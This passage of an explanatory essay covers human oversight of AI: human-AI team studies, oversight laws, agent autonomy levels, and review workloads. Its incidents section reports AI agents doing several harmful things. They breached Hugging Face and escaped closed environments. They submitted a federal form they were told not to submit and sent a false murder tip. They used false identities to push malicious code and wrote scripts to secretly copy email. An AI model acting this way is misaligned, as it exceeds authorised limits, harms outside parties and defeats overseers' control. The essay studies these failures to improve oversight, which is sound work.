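These experiments concentrate on failures. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is broader, combining 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports the results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. A *g* of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

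People with AI did clearly better than people without it (*g* = 0.64). But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07). This second comparison varied a great deal:

| Type of experiment | Combination compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| People chose from fixed options | −0.27 |
| People created something, such as a text or picture | +0.19 |
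| The person was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The AI was better than the person | −0.54 |

The gain for creative tasks could be due to chance, since it came from only 34 results, but the difference between creative and decision tasks was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people can hand the routine parts of creative work to the AI, while in most of the decision experiments the person and the AI each made the whole decision.

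An experiment that used the same set-up for different tasks shows most clearly how the result depends on whether people or the AI are better at the task. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 69%. This is probably because people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI, while those who are bad at it overrule it at the wrong times.

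This supports Bainbridge's point about checking a machine that is better than its checker. It is also a problem for oversight in general, because as AI improves, it will outperform people at more tasks. But the experiments measured average performance, and a supervisor's main purpose may be to prevent a few disasters. A supervisor who slightly lowered the average could still be worth having if she prevented a fatal mistake. Research on vigilance gives some reason to doubt that she would notice it.

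Most of the 2024 data came from before generative AI was widely used. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People working with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). The second result comes from only 54 experiments, because few researchers had tested the AI by itself. Leaving out eight experiments with unusual results reduced the loss to *g* = −0.20. The confidence intervals for 2024 and 2026 overlap, so the figures don't show that the problem is getting worse.

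The new analysis includes only peer-reviewed experiments. Because these take time to publish, many must have used older models than people were using in October 2026. AI agents also did nearly all the work of finding papers, reading them and extracting the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, and a model from another company re-examined samples of the same size. The model agreed with 83% of the decisions on which papers to include and found no wrong numbers in the data it checked. These results are encouraging, but the analysis still depends on a small amount of human supervision.

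### When the law requires a human overseer

Many governments nevertheless treat a human overseer as the main safeguard against bad algorithms. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) examined 41 laws, proposals, official guidelines and related documents. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green criticises relying on people to check individual decisions, such as a judge considering a defendant's risk score. He does not object to other forms of human control over algorithms.

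Green first argues that most people can't do what these policies require. An agency can get around a ban on fully automated decisions by having an official approve everything. Officials who do use their judgement often use it badly. Police in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system thought three times as many were correct as actually were. American judges often overrule risk scores, but frequently to detain people the algorithm recommended releasing. They also tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

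A judge may have good reasons to depart from a score, since the score leaves out things the law requires her to consider, but treating people with the same score differently by race is much harder to justify. As contrary evidence, Green also mentions that staff who used a child-welfare algorithm in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors.

Green's second argument is that the promise of oversight makes faulty systems look acceptable. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld one man's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the program. Green points out that if a score never changes a sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if a score does change sentences, the court needed to establish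 that it was good enough.

Human oversight can also shift blame from the people who sell and adopt a system to the people who use it. When Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the investigators could have been more thorough, but considers the people who sold and adopted the system more responsible. The investigators did have more opportunity to prevent the harm than a woman monitoring thirty driverless taxis would.

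These cases show that agencies can use a human overseer as an excuse for adopting a bad algorithm, but not how many agencies would have rejected the algorithm if the law had not allowed that excuse.

Green's remedy is to move the main check from the individual decision to the decision to adopt the algorithm. An agency would have to explain in writing why it should use the algorithm at all. Some uses would be forbidden however accurate the software was, and he would include facial recognition by the police. For the rest, the answer depends on how reliable the algorithm is and how much discretion the decision needs:

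- If the algorithm is reliable and the decision follows clear rules, the algorithm can decide mostly or entirely alone.
- If the algorithm is unreliable and the decision needs discretion, people should decide without it.
- In the mixed cases, people should make most or all of the decisions, and the algorithm should help only where rigorous research shows a benefit.

The agency would also need evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. It would then publish the report and could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved it.

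This gives people control over goals and limits while they have time to think. It would probably be slow, and an agency that wanted a particular product could write a flattering report that few members of the public had the time or knowledge to challenge. But requiring evidence about oversight would be valuable on its own. For example, the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to let overseers remain aware of automation bias, but the studies Green cites found that the bias persists after training and explicit instructions to check the machine.

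### Which designs help?

An agency looking for such evidence would find many ideas but rather few measured effects. Rest has some of the clearest support, since a half-hour break completely restored the attention of Mackworth's volunteers. It is also expensive, because alternating half-hour watches and breaks requires two people for every post.

Bainbridge recommended using automatic alarms to monitor the system, and if necessary alarms to monitor other alarms, though too many would confuse the operator. She also wanted automatic systems to fail in an obvious way, since a computer that keeps compensating for a growing fault can hide it until the fault is beyond anyone's control. Where stopping is simple and inexpensive, she thought the system should shut itself down.

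When an AI gives advice on individual cases, one promising approach is to have people decide before they see its recommendation. Green cites experiments in which this kind of design improved decisions, but he does not give the size of the effect. In one of them, by Buçinca and colleagues (2021), people relied less on wrong advice when the design made them think for themselves, but they rated the most effective designs lowest. Deciding first also takes longer, so a busy hospital might drop the step.

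Seeing an AI's assessment doesn't always make people's decisions more accurate. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which 20 people scanned the same five patients with ultrasound and decided whether each needed a biopsy. They were right 69.8% of the time before they saw the AI's assessment and 69.2% afterwards. Five patients are too few to establish whether the AI helps, but recording both decisions shows how often people change a right answer to a wrong one after seeing its assessment.

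Neither showing people how confident the AI is nor explaining its answer made a significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis. Explanations can even make people trust wrong advice more. In the 2026 analysis, experiments with explanations showed larger gains over people working alone, but Vaccaro and colleagues call this comparison exploratory, and those experiments may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

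*Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a 2026 study, reports that such warnings make people less likely to adopt an AI's bias. They are easy to add, but people may stop noticing a warning that they see hundreds of times a day. A stronger measure is to withhold some of the AI's recommendations, which *From model failure to system harm* describes as a way to reduce automation bias. People then have to work without help in those cases, including some where the recommendation would have been good.

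Giving people and AI different parts of a task reduces the need for checking. In the 2026 analysis, experiments that did this had better results, both compared with people alone and compared with the better of people or AI alone, though this finding is also exploratory. The 2024 analysis found only three experiments that had assigned the parts in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily have been chance.

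Organisations can also deliberately insert mistakes to see whether reviewers catch them, much as human computation projects test volunteers with questions that have known answers. *The extended hollowed mind* proposes that researchers use this method to measure oversight, but does not report a trial. If the council added ten planted mistakes to every 1,000 housing decisions and the reviewer caught 60% of those too, about one in four of her flags would be justified, instead of one in 34, so she would have more reason to keep looking.

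The council would also learn how good she was at catching mistakes. After 10,000 real decisions, she would have faced 100 planted mistakes. If she caught 60, her true rate would probably be between 50% and 70%. Real mistakes would be a poorer measure, because the software would have made only about ten in that time and the council might never hear about those she missed. The drawbacks are that she would have 1% more to read, and somebody would have to invent believable mistakes and make sure that none reached a claimant.

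Bainbridge thought it would be wrong to make a computer fail more often just to keep its operator alert, because the operator would stop trusting it. She mentions an experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operator made the decisions anyway and had the extra work of checking the computer. The council could reduce the risk of the reviewer losing trust in the system by telling her that some mistakes are planted and showing her afterwards which ones they were.

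None of this maintains the skills operators need to take over. To maintain them, Bainbridge recommended a short period of manual control in every shift or, where that is impractical, regular practice on a simulator. Such training should cover failures of the automation itself, but 737 MAX pilots were not trained for these. Operators cannot rehearse faults that nobody has foreseen, so Bainbridge wanted them to practise general problem-solving strategies as well as fixed procedures. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little experience from real failures.

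## Can people keep control of AI agents that work for hours unattended?

Bainbridge's operators each monitored one industrial process, but a person who sets AI agents to work may be responsible for dozens at once and may go home while they run. How much control she keeps depends on which of their actions are checked and how soon someone notices a bad one.

### How long agents can work

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, tracks how difficult a task agents can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time, with length measured by how long a human expert needs. To estimate this, METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks, runs each model six times on every task, and fits a curve relating success to length.

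*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that models such as OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of around 110 minutes, and that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) cites an estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which METR added to its chart in December 2025. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The longest horizon was therefore probably at least 16 hours.

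A 16-hour horizon means that METR expects an agent to fail half the time on tasks that take a human expert 16 hours. The agent does not necessarily run for that long, because agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. The failures are uneven across tasks. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and all have clear criteria for success, whereas agents do worse on messier work.

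The main limitation of time horizons as evidence about human control is that they only measure whether an agent finishes a task. METR looks for runs in which the agent cheated, but an agent could still complete a task in a way its owner would have forbidden.

Anthropic measured how long its coding agent, Claude Code, works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Half of these turns last less than about 45 seconds. The longest turn in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes by January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. These figures come from interactive sessions, in which a user is likely to be nearby. Anthropic adds that some multi-agent systems now run for hours by themselves.

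### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe five levels of autonomy by the role that is left for the user. The agent that books a trip to Lisbon could work at any of them:

| Level and user's role | What the agent does | What the traveller can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Suggests flights while she plans the trip | Direct all the work |
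| 2. Collaborator | Shares a plan with her and compares fares while she chooses a hotel | Edit the plan or take over at any time |
| 3. Consultant | Plans and does most of the work, and asks about her preferences | Pause it and request changes, but perhaps not take over |
| 4. Approver | Works alone until it needs a password or wants to pay | Approve or refuse, and decide beforehand what needs approval |
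| 5. Observer | Does everything, including paying | Read the log or shut the agent down |

Feng and colleagues mainly argue that developers choose an agent's level of autonomy. A very capable agent can still consult its user before every action, and a weak one can run unsupervised if its task is simple. They also distinguish autonomy from the power that an agent's tools give it. An agent that can use only a calculator could work alone all day without doing much harm.

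This is more useful for long jobs than Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels, because it describes the user's role in a whole task. But it is a single scale, and it leaves out most limits on what the agent can do. A level 5 agent whose payment card has a €600 limit could be safer than a level 3 agent with an unlimited card.

Level 4 is appealing for unattended work because the agent asks the user for little. Feng and colleagues warn that users who have stopped paying attention may approve whatever the agent requests, and that an agent with aims of its own could exploit this. The agent must also recognise which actions are important enough to need approval. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which helps organisations sort their agents by risk, adopts the five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones.

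Feng and colleagues think the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They make exceptions for work so complex that people would worsen the result by intervening, and for closed environments, such as simulations, where the agent's actions cannot affect the outside world.

"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" proposes that an independent body issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The developer would have to renew the certificate after giving the agent a new tool or moving it to a new environment. To find the level, testers would first let the agent try its tasks alone, then add a little more human help in each round until it passed.

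That test measures how much help the agent needs, but the levels are supposed to describe how much control the user has. A capable agent might finish the task even when nobody answers its questions, and so count as level 5, although its user can edit the plan and take over at any time.

### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, would rule out the top level. Their own scale is based on how much of the program the AI model controls. At the bottom, the model produces text that has no effect on what the program does next. At successively higher levels, it chooses between paths that people have written, chooses which tools to use, and decides whether to continue and what to do next. At the top, it writes and runs new code. Mitchell and colleagues call an agent fully autonomous if it can do this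 "beyond predefined constraints".

Mitchell and colleagues considered 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety, and asked how the benefits and risks for each change as an agent's autonomy increases. Some benefits grow, because an agent that needs less guidance can help with more tasks, but the risks to privacy, security and safety grow too. An agent that can write new code can create processes that the limits people set in advance do not cover. Steps that look safe separately may also combine to do harm. They conclude that semi-autonomous agents offer a better balance of benefits and risks, and that full autonomy has many foreseeable harms and no clear benefit.

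Their historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People found the error by comparing different warning systems. They had some time and a second source of information, which someone supervising a fast agent may lack.

Mitchell and colleagues themselves discuss some replies. Supporters of full autonomy say it could help people understand human intelligence or compensate for human error. Others want artificial general intelligence, which some expect to be fully autonomous, to help with problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control over such a system too. This answer is limited but sound, because the hoped-for benefits come mainly from what the system can do, which Feng and colleagues give good reasons to treat separately from its autonomy.

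The exception for work that people would make worse is a stronger reply. Vaccaro and colleagues' experiments suggest that people do make the work worse when the AI is better at the task. That is a reason for people to stop correcting individual steps, but they could still set limits and keep an off-switch, which even Feng and colleagues' level 5 has.

The definition is the weakest part of the argument. Ordinary coding agents routinely write and run new code, so read literally, the scale already puts them at the top level, even if a user approves every command. The words "beyond predefined constraints" exclude them only if the constraints hold, which may not be clear until an agent gets past one. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such scales, states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. A ban could therefore cover many existing products or none, depending on its wording.

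Mitchell and colleagues also worked mostly from product descriptions, surveys and earlier research, so they could identify risks but not measure how quickly those risks grow. All four worked at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's agents broke into the platform in 2026, 17 months after the paper appeared, and the break-in provided some of the missing evidence.

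### Fifty agents and one supervisor

Suppose a company runs 50 agents, each of which takes 120 actions an hour, for a total of 6,000. A supervisor who needs 30 seconds to check each action can check 120 an hour, or 2% of the total. Checking every action would take 50 people, one for each agent, and would probably cost more than the agents save.

The company could instead install a filter that shows her only the 1% of actions that look most risky. She would then see 60 an hour and could check them in 30 minutes. But she would have no direct control over the other 5,940, so her control would depend on what the filter misses.

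Suppose that one action in 1,000 is harmful, which makes six an hour, and that she recognises every harmful action she sees.

| | Filter catches 90% of harmful actions | Filter catches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Actions she checks in an hour | 60 | 60 |
| Harmful actions she stops in an hour | 5.4 | 3 |
| Harmful actions she misses in an hour | 0.6 | 3 |
| Harmful actions she misses in eight hours | About 5 | 24 |

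Even the weaker filter is much better than none. If she checked a random 2% of the actions, she would find a harmful one only about once every eight hours. But her workload is the same with either filter, so she can't tell from it which one she has. Automation bias may also lead her to assume that whatever the filter lets through is safe.

She could spend her spare half-hour checking 60 randomly chosen actions that the filter had dismissed. With the weaker filter, she would find a missed harmful action about once every 33 hours of work, and with the better one about once every 165 hours. She could need weeks to tell which filter she had. She would find out sooner by planting harmless test actions, as the housing council could plant mistakes.

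If she is away for eight hours overnight, 480 flagged actions pile up, and she needs four hours to clear them. Agents that wait for her answer will get little done overnight if their work depends on those actions. If they don't wait, she can only review what they have already done. Even when she is at work, if all 50 agents share a fault and she takes ten minutes to notice it, they will have taken another 1,000 actions.

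### How people supervise coding agents

By default, Claude Code asks its user to approve each action, but users can choose to approve everything automatically. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving actions to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary.

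This is plausible, but interruptions are weak evidence of careful supervision. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much. The figures do not show how many actions users would have stopped if they had noticed them. People who stayed for 750 sessions and those who gave up earlier may also have differed from the start. A later Anthropic study found that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code, which is a long time to stay alert.

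Anthropic also examined nearly a million tool calls, each a single use of a tool by an agent, from other companies' products built on its models. People were involved in some way in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks but only 67% for complex ones. About 80% of calls appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 0.8% appeared to take an irreversible action, such as emailing a customer. Claude classified the calls and often overestimated human involvement, so the true level is probably lower.

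If the supervisor's 50 agents took the same proportion of irreversible actions as those in Anthropic's data, they would take 48 an hour, and she could check them all in 24 minutes. But this would require a reliable way to recognise them. Almost half of the tool calls in the data were for software engineering, where work is comparatively easy to test before release. Agents that handle payments or patients' records might take irreversible actions much more often.

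Agents can also ask for supervision. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped itself more often than users interrupted it. This helps only when the agent recognises that it is unsure, because an agent that confidently misunderstands its instructions will not ask.

Anthropic argues that laws should not require people to approve every action, because this would slow the work without necessarily making it safer. The company sells these agents and benefits from lighter rules, but the arithmetic for 50 agents supports this argument. Anthropic proposes instead that people should be able to monitor agents and intervene effectively, but a regulator would find that much harder to check.

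### When output doubles

Companies can also check the finished work. Programmers usually submit a change to shared code as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling their output with AI.

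The company reached the goal after ten months. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when about 90% carried a label that marked them as AI-written. The company's total grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
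|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were roughly 310 at the end. On these percentages, the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The number with written comments also rose, from 39 to about 65, so people were not working less, but they could not keep up with the increase in pull requests.

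AI-written pull requests were about as likely to get a human review as the same developer's other pull requests that month. So the decline in review seems to have come more from the volume of work than from special trust in AI code.

The effect on quality is uncertain. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that these measures miss undiscovered faults and code that will be hard to maintain. They treat the gain in output as an upper bound for the industry because the company had an unusually generous AI budget. The company's goal counted only completed pull requests, so a manager watching that number would have seen the success but not that people were reading less of the code.

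Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI research code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, but fewer than 30% of those from contributors who ran fleets of agents. The agents do not explain the whole gap, because people reviewed only about 50% of these contributors' pull requests in early 2024, before such tools were in use. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made jointly by people and AI were closed without an explicit review.

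When people do review AI-written code, it may take more effort. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. He et al. found no such increase at their company, though reviewers there left about 9% more comments on AI-written changes.

### The incidents of 2026

Code reviewers know where to look for problems, but people may not know where to look when an agent acts outside its task. Control then depends on how far the agent goes beyond what people authorised and how long they take to notice and stop it.

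In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to solve a set of cybersecurity problems that OpenAI had given them as a test. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* dates the breach to 11 to 13 July and reports that OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, six days after the breach ended. People had set the goal, but the limits on the agents failed. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says the agents also took control of a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure. OpenAI described their actions as an unintended by-product of trying to solve the test.

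The other cases are harder to measure:

| Case | What people had authorised | What happened | How long people took to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Solving problems in a test | Agents broke into another company's systems | Eight days at OpenAI |
| Australian Medicare statistics portal, June | Unclear | An OpenAI research agent accessed it | Unclear |
| US government websites, summer | Searching for information | Agents went beyond their instructions | Unclear, but OpenAI disclosed it on 25 September |
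| OpenAI research model, September | Work in a closed environment | It gained limited internet access | Unclear, but OpenAI says it contained the incident |

Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* lists the Medicare case among the year's breaches, but that is weak evidence of how serious it was. The incidents on US government websites are better documented. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that in one of them, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. The harm seems to have been small, but nobody had asked the agents to do this, and the public didn't hear about it until weeks or months later.

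Other companies had similar problems. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules*, reports that on 9 October Anthropic disclosed that its agents had sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police and submitted a federal form that they had been told not to submit. Tribune Online dates the tip to July. The form is the clearest case for judging control, because the agent ignored an instruction that set exactly the right limit. An instruction is a weak limit if the agent is still able to submit the form.

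In another case, a person outside the test stopped an agent. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute gave agents a cybersecurity exercise with internet access and some safeguards turned off. According to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, the agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used false identities to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer, whom nobody had told about the test, refused. He or she had the final say over what entered the project and knew enough to use that authority.

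In October, three US agencies published voluntary guidance on such events, which they call "control incidents". The term covers significant actions that highly capable agents take without direction from an operator or an attacker, and that breach limits concerning their task or human oversight. A shared definition should make cases easier to compare, especially if companies also report when they noticed each one.

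These incidents do not show how often agents go wrong in ordinary use. Many took place during tests or research, sometimes with safeguards off, and nobody knows how many similar runs caused no trouble. Unnoticed incidents are also missing. After July, OpenAI reviewed its agents' past activity, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). That suggests the well-known cases were only part of the total.

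### Pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI also halted training in September, which Condon describes as its second halt in three months, after one that followed the Hugging Face breach. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. An 11-day pause would therefore have started about 20 September, but Condon reports that the decision came hours after the disclosure on 25 September. The two accounts may refer to different steps, since a company can stop one training run before the rest.

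OpenAI used the pause to have teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. They found previously unknown weaknesses, some of which let them reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these and resumed training without internet access. It also found that no agent had an easy way out that would have escaped its monitoring, which is reassuring, but this comes from OpenAI's own test. METR and Redwood Research, another group that evaluates AI safety, reported in October that a review earlier in the year had found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected the safeguards on its products, but the two groups had not verified this.

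These breakouts weaken Feng and colleagues' second exception for level 5 agents, which is that they can be left alone in a closed environment. This holds only if the environment stays closed, and capable agents are good at finding ways out.

A company could also withhold a new model that fails to stay within its limits in tests. That is probably the safest way to stop a system, because nobody outside the company depends on it yet.

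The pauses show that people could still stop these systems in the autumn of 2026. But the company decided whether to do so. It had a strong commercial interest in continuing, and the organisations its agents had entered had no say. The incidents also continued. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that a few weeks earlier an agent had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, according to Hindustan Times.

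### Controls that designers can offer

Designers have five main ways to keep people in control of an agent that works alone. Each preserves something different:

| Control | What it preserves | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of risky steps | Control over single actions | The agent or filter does not recognise the risk, or the user approves without looking |
| Limited permissions | Control over limits | A permitted tool has a harmful use, or the agent finds a gap |
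| Reversible actions | Control over single actions after they happen, and a safer stop | Information has leaked, or somebody has already relied on the result |
| Logs | The understanding that all four kinds of control need | Nobody reads them in time, or they are incomplete |
| Pauses and off-switches | Control over stopping | Nobody notices a reason to use them |

Narrow permissions are the best protection when no one is watching an agent. As Eurasia Review notes, permission to use a tool is different from permission for every use of it. An agent that compares prices may need access to a shop's website, but it does not need a way to pay. Software should enforce such limits because instructions can fail, as they did when agents submitted the federal form after being told not to.

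Approval works best when people save it for a few actions that matter. The traveller could let her agent search all night but require approval before it pays or shares her passport number. She would then have two or three decisions to make in the morning and enough time to consider each one properly.

A user needs to approve fewer of an agent's actions in advance if she can undo them later. If the agent books a fare overnight that she can cancel free of charge within 24 hours, she can check it in the morning. Shneiderman's interface principles include reversible actions for much the same reason. But nobody can undo the release of private information, and cancelling a thousand bookings may be hard even if cancelling one is easy.

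Pausing an agent is more useful than shutting it down because pausing preserves its work. At Feng and colleagues' level 3, the user can pause an agent at a particular step, ask for changes and let it continue. At level 5, she can only shut everything down, and she may delay doing so if it means losing a night's work. Someone who supervises many agents also needs a way to pause them all at once, which Shneiderman's control centres could provide.

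None of the five controls does much to preserve control over goals. An agent could stay within its permissions, keep perfect logs and take only reversible actions while working on the wrong problem. To keep control over goals, the user needs to see the agent's plan before it starts and answer its questions along the way. Feng and colleagues' levels 2 and 3 are better for this than level 4, at which the agent shows its plan but does not ask for comments. In Anthropic's study, Claude Code stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops).

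The Hugging Face breach shows why pauses should not depend entirely on people. For eight days, nobody at OpenAI noticed a reason to press an off-switch, so a working one would have been little use. Software can pause an agent automatically if it tries to contact a system outside an approved list, or if a flagged action has waited an hour for an answer. Some pauses will be false alarms, and an overnight job may be half finished by morning. For most jobs, these are minor drawbacks compared with finding out a week later what the agent did.
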